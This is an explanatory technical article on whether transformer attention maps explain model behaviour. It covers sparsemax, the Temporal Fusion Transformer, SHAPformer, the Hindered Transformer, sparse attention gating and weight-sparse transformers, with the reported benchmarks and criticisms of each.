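Ordinary softmax attention can be hard to inspect too. With 100,000 tokens, one head's map has 10 billion entries, or 20 gigabytes at two bytes each, and a large model has hundreds or thousands of heads. Fast attention code such as FlashAttention therefore calculates the weights in small blocks and discards each block after using it, which produces the same output without storing the whole map. With an open model, researchers can get the full map for short texts by switching to slower code. For long texts, they can recalculate only the rows they need from the queries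 and keys. The last token's row, for example, has only 100,000 entries per head.

Outsiders can do none of this with a closed model. A company that offers its model only through a website or programming interface normally returns text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few words, but no queries, keys or attention weights. Kamath and colleagues could trace attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku because they work at Anthropic. Outsiders have to use black-box methods such as leave-one-out, LIME or RISE, which work the same way whether or not the model is a transformer. These methods are also slow. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, rollout took 0.04 seconds per image and Grad-CAM 0.03, while RISE took 0.67 seconds and covering each part of the image in turn took 11 seconds.

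## Models designed so that their attention maps explain more

Researchers can also change a model's design so that its attention map has to be informative. In an ordinary transformer, a token with a small attention weight can still affect the answer through other tokens, other heads or later layers. The most successful designs block some of these routes, so the model can't use what the map leaves out.

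### Sparse attention over mixed vectors

Softmax gives every token some weight, so a reader has to decide which small weights to ignore. An alternative called sparsemax subtracts the same number from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the number chosen so that the remaining weights add up to one. For scores of 1.2, 0.8 and −0.5, it subtracts 0.5 and gives weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, while softmax gives 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10. When a weight is exactly zero, the vector at that position adds nothing to the sum.

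This guarantee covers vectors, not words. Suppose all the weight is on position 2, whose vector draws 30% of its content from word 1, 40% from word 2 and 30% from word 3. The map highlights one word, but the answer depends on three. More generally, let hⱼ be the vector at position j, αⱼ its weight, and c = Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ the sum that determines the output y. With the weights held fixed, the influence of word i is

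∂y/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ αⱼ (∂y/∂c)(∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ)

Setting most of the weights to zero removes terms from this sum, but each remaining term still includes every word that reached hⱼ.

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested this on LSTMs and transformers that classified film reviews by sentiment and newsgroup posts by topic. They used gradients to measure how evenly each vector depended on the words of the text, from 0 (one word) to 1 (all words equally). The averages were between 0.48 and 0.93 with softmax and between 0.46 and 0.91 with sparsemax, so the vectors were far from representing single words in either case. The final answer also depended on many words, however sparse the attention was.

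Meister and colleagues also suggest that sparse attention may explain a model's answers even less well, but the evidence is weak. In five of six comparisons, the vectors were slightly less mixed with sparsemax than with softmax. They write that influence on the answer spreads over more words as attention gets sparser, yet the correlations they report are negative, which would mean the opposite.

On film reviews, they found that attention agreed less with gradients as it became sparser. Part of this drop may come from their statistic, Kendall's τ-b. When most weights are tied at zero, τ-b can't get close to 1 unless the gradients have similar ties. If attention put all its weight on the most important word of a 179-word review, τ-b would still be only about 0.11. The results therefore show that sparse attention fails to identify a small set of influential words, but not that it is worse than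 softmax.

### Shared values in the Temporal Fusion Transformer

Averaging the maps of several heads normally loses information, because each head multiplies its weights by different values. Suppose one head puts weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on two tokens, and another puts 0.1 and 0.9 on them. The average weight on each token is 0.5, but if the first head's values are all zero, the output comes almost entirely from the second token.

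Lim, Arık and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*, removed this problem by making all heads use the same values. If Aₕ is the attention map of head h, H the number of heads, and V the shared values, the average of the heads' outputs is

(1/H) Σₕ (AₕV) = ((1/H) Σₕ Aₕ) V

The averaged map therefore contains exactly the weights that the layer applies. Lim and colleagues also used only one attention layer "to preserve explainability", so nobody has to combine maps from several layers.

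The design makes averaging over heads exact, but an attention weight can still differ from an input's influence for other reasons. An LSTM processes the series before the attention layer, so a weight on Monday applies to a vector that may also contain information from Sunday. The value vectors can differ in length, a gate after the attention layer can suppress its output, and another connection bypasses the layer.

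Lim and colleagues gave examples to support their description of the attention as interpretable. The average weights peaked at daily intervals for electricity use and road traffic, and more weakly at weekly intervals for shop sales. For stock market volatility, the weights were spread evenly on average, but the pattern changed around the 2008 financial crisis. These maps are plausible, but the researchers didn't test whether removing the highlighted time steps changed the forecasts more than removing others. When they replaced the attention weights with a learned table that was the same for every input, forecasts got worse on the whole, so the model benefits from adjusting its weights to the input.

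The Temporal Fusion Transformer didn't seem to sacrifice accuracy. Its median forecasts had losses 7% lower on average than those of the next best method. However, it wasn't compared with the same model using ordinary attention heads, so the effect of sharing values on accuracy is unknown. In a later comparison on electricity demand in part of Germany, its average error was 391 megawatts, against 263 for a standard transformer (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025, *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*).

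Hertel and colleagues also tested the model's other built-in explanation, a set of weights that select among input variables such as temperature or the hour of the day. They generated artificial data from a known formula, so they knew how much each variable mattered. The Temporal Fusion Transformer forecast these data as accurately as a standard transformer, but its selection weights didn't match the variables' true importance, and two variables that were pure noise received some weight.

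The weights on noise are weak evidence by themselves, because a softmax never gives exactly zero. The overall mismatch is more serious, though it isn't evidence about the attention over time. People still treat that attention as a measure of importance. For example, *Improving prediction region accuracy in marine animal movement with temporal fusion transformer* uses the weights to estimate which time windows affect the output most.

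Hertel and colleagues' own model, SHAPformer, instead uses attention to hide groups of variables. During training, they repeatedly blocked attention to some groups, so the model learned to forecast without them. To explain a forecast, they run the model with every combination of groups hidden and calculate each group's average effect. A hidden group can't influence the forecast, and because the model was trained with groups hidden, this method avoids the unfamiliar inputs that weaken ordinary deletion tests.

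SHAPformer's importances were close to the true ones on the artificial data, though the model underestimated the effect of the month. On the German data, its error was about 1% higher than the standard transformer's, and training took several times as long. Its explanations come from blocking attention and comparing the resulting forecasts, not from reading the attention weights.

### Image classifiers that add up patches

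*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) describes the Hindered Transformer (HiT), a vision transformer that limits the mixing of patches by letting only the classification token attend to them. Its feed-forward blocks process the patches but not the classification token.

As a result, the classification token's final vector is a sum of contributions from individual patches in individual layers. Applying the linear classifier to each contribution gives every patch a score, and these scores add up to the score of the chosen class. If three patches contribute 5, −2 and 1, the class score is 4. Unlike an attention map, a map of these scores includes the values and the classifier's coefficients, and its negative scores can show evidence against a class.

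The sum is exact, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing a patch, because the other patches then get more weight and the classification token may attend to different ones in later layers.

Jeanneret and colleagues compared HiT's own maps with rollout and Grad-CAM on the same trained models. An insertion test adds the highest-ranked regions to a blank image first, so the class probability should rise quickly if the map is good. On ImageNet, HiT's maps scored 0.57, Grad-CAM 0.49 and rollout 0.40. On photographs of cars, HiT's maps were also best in the deletion test, scoring 0.09 against 0.13 and 0.16 for the other two methods (lower is better). When the researchers replaced the model's learned parameters with random ones, the maps changed greatly, as they should if they depend on what the model has learned.

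They also compared HiT with other designs that limit which patches a model uses. A-ViT discards patches as it goes through the layers to save computing time, and a map can show the layer at which each patch was discarded. A discarded patch can't contribute directly to later layers, though other patches may already carry its information. ProtoPFormer uses attention rollout to choose the patches for its final comparison with learned examples of object parts. It has the same weakness, because those patches have already exchanged information with others.

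These are the accuracies of the smaller versions, with DeiT-S and DeiT3-S as ordinary vision transformers:

| Model | What its map restricts | ImageNet | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT3-S | nothing | 81.4% | 83.1% | 93.0% |
| DeiT-S | nothing | 79.8% | 83.0% | 92.4% |
| A-ViT-S | which patches reach later layers | 78.6% | – | – |
| ProtoPFormer-S | which patches enter the last step | – | 84.9% | 90.9% |
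| HiT-S | each patch's contribution to the sum | 71.4% | 76.1% | 85.2% |

HiT offers the strongest guarantee but loses the most accuracy. Its larger version reached 75.0% on ImageNet, while DeiT3-B reached 83.6%, so HiT made about 50% more errors. Jeanneret and colleagues call the trade-off reasonable, but whether it is depends on what the model is used for.

HiT also gives up some precision in its maps to improve accuracy. Between some layers, it averages blocks of 2 × 2 neighbouring patches, and the map then divides each block's contribution equally among its patches. Without this averaging, the smaller version's maps became more precise, but its accuracy fell from 71.4% to 67.8%. Replacing the averaging with a convolution raised another version's accuracy from 65.6% to 75.9%, but the convolution mixed neighbouring patches in a way that the map can't separate.

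Another vision transformer, IA-ViT, produces a map without limiting the classifier. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) describes its second component, which has a single attention head and is trained to reproduce the main classifier's answers. This component's attention map did better in insertion and deletion tests than maps computed after training. But the main classifier doesn't use the map, so the map can misrepresent how the classifier reached its answer without changing that answer. The second component also receives patch representations in which earlier layers have already mixed information from different patches.

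### Closing most of the links between tokens

Language models can't avoid mixing tokens so easily, because the meaning of a word depends on its context. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* keeps the mixing but makes it sparse in every layer. For each pair of tokens in a head, the query and key determine the probability that a gate opens. The model multiplies the ordinary attention weight by 1 if the gate is open and by 0 if it is closed, so a closed gate stops any value from passing between the two tokens in that head.

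The researchers continued training existing models with a penalty on the expected number of open gates. The penalty automatically increased when prediction loss was below a target and decreased when it was above. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links, fewer than ten per head for a text of 64 tokens. OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44%. The targets allowed the loss to rise from 3.48 to 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to 2.29 for OLMo. OLMo largely kept its performance on standard benchmarks.

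With so few links, a model's computation is much easier to trace. On a task where GPT-2 had to copy a string of letters, accounting for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer took 61 heads in the ordinary model but only 9 in the sparse one. Most of the 9 showed a clear induction pattern. Across several tasks, sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections between components.

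The sparse maps constrain the model more than Meister and colleagues' maps did, because the gates apply in every layer. A word can reach the answer only along a chain of open links, so readers can trace its possible routes. A single link can still carry mixed information, and the feed-forward blocks are unchanged. The formula also leaves a small gap, because the softmax includes tokens whose gates are closed, and these can still reduce the weights of the others.

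The explanation applies to the sparse model, which may work differently from the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter's second models showed that similar predictions don't guarantee similar mechanisms. The researchers advise against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as the method's main drawback. However, SPARTAN, a related system that models how objects behave, learned sparse attention from the start.

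### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Sparse attention reduces the number of links between tokens, but each link can still carry a vector with hundreds of entries. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead made the learned matrices sparse in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries of every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

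For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest part of each model, or circuit, that could solve the task with the activity of everything else fixed at its average. The circuits had, on average, about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits of ordinary models with the same prediction loss. The full model depends on these circuits, since removing one severely damaged its performance on the task.

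One circuit, with just nine connections, decides whether a Python string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. An early feed-forward block has one neuron that detects an opening quotation mark and another that distinguishes single from double marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal in its keys and the second's in its values, so the last token attends to the opening mark and copies its type. An attention map would show where the head attends, but the circuit also shows why it attends there and what it copies.

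Another circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two. One head attends almost equally to all previous tokens, so its attention map is nearly flat and explains less than the readable circuit does. The head's value responds to opening brackets, so the head calculates their average frequency, and a later head tests whether this average is high enough for a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

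Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, and each of the three circuits the researchers studied closely took about a day of work. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned translations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, the ordinary model's answer changed as expected, but these results are preliminary.

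Even a readable circuit can misrepresent the model it comes from. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the small circuits on sentences where a model had to choose "he" or "she" to match a name. One head attended strongly to the name in the full model but equally to every token in the extracted circuit, because the extraction had removed the head's queries and keys. The circuit still worked because the remaining values responded almost only to names.

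Drori also extracted a circuit of about 30 parts that performed a nonsense task with over 95% accuracy, predicting "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. The circuit for the real task had about 10 parts. Drori attributes the nonsense result to the extraction method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. The criticism applies only partly to Gao and colleagues' circuits, because Drori set the activity of removed parts to zero instead of its average, which made circuits smaller but perhaps less faithful.

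Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single parameters without choosing tasks in advance. They removed parameters individually from feed-forward blocks and had a language model write a short rule for when each one mattered. A rule counted only if it reliably held on new text. By this standard, 15% of the nonzero parameters they sampled from one of Gao and colleagues' models had a simple description, as did 9.6% in another sparse model. The figure was 1.5% for an ordinary model with the same architecture as the second, and 0.4% for Pythia-70m. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero parameters in the sparse models still have no such description. The study also didn't cover the matrices that determine attention.

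Removing parameters after training doesn't seem to bring the same benefit. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the parameters of a trained vision transformer and compared the circuits behind its decisions about 100 classes. The average circuit contained 15.0% of the original model's parts. After pruning and retraining, the circuits were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger when Zhang required them to reproduce the decisions equally well. They contained fewer parameters only because the whole model did. The heatmaps seemed to improve in a deletion test, but the pruned models also lost confidence faster when Zhang deleted pixels in random order.
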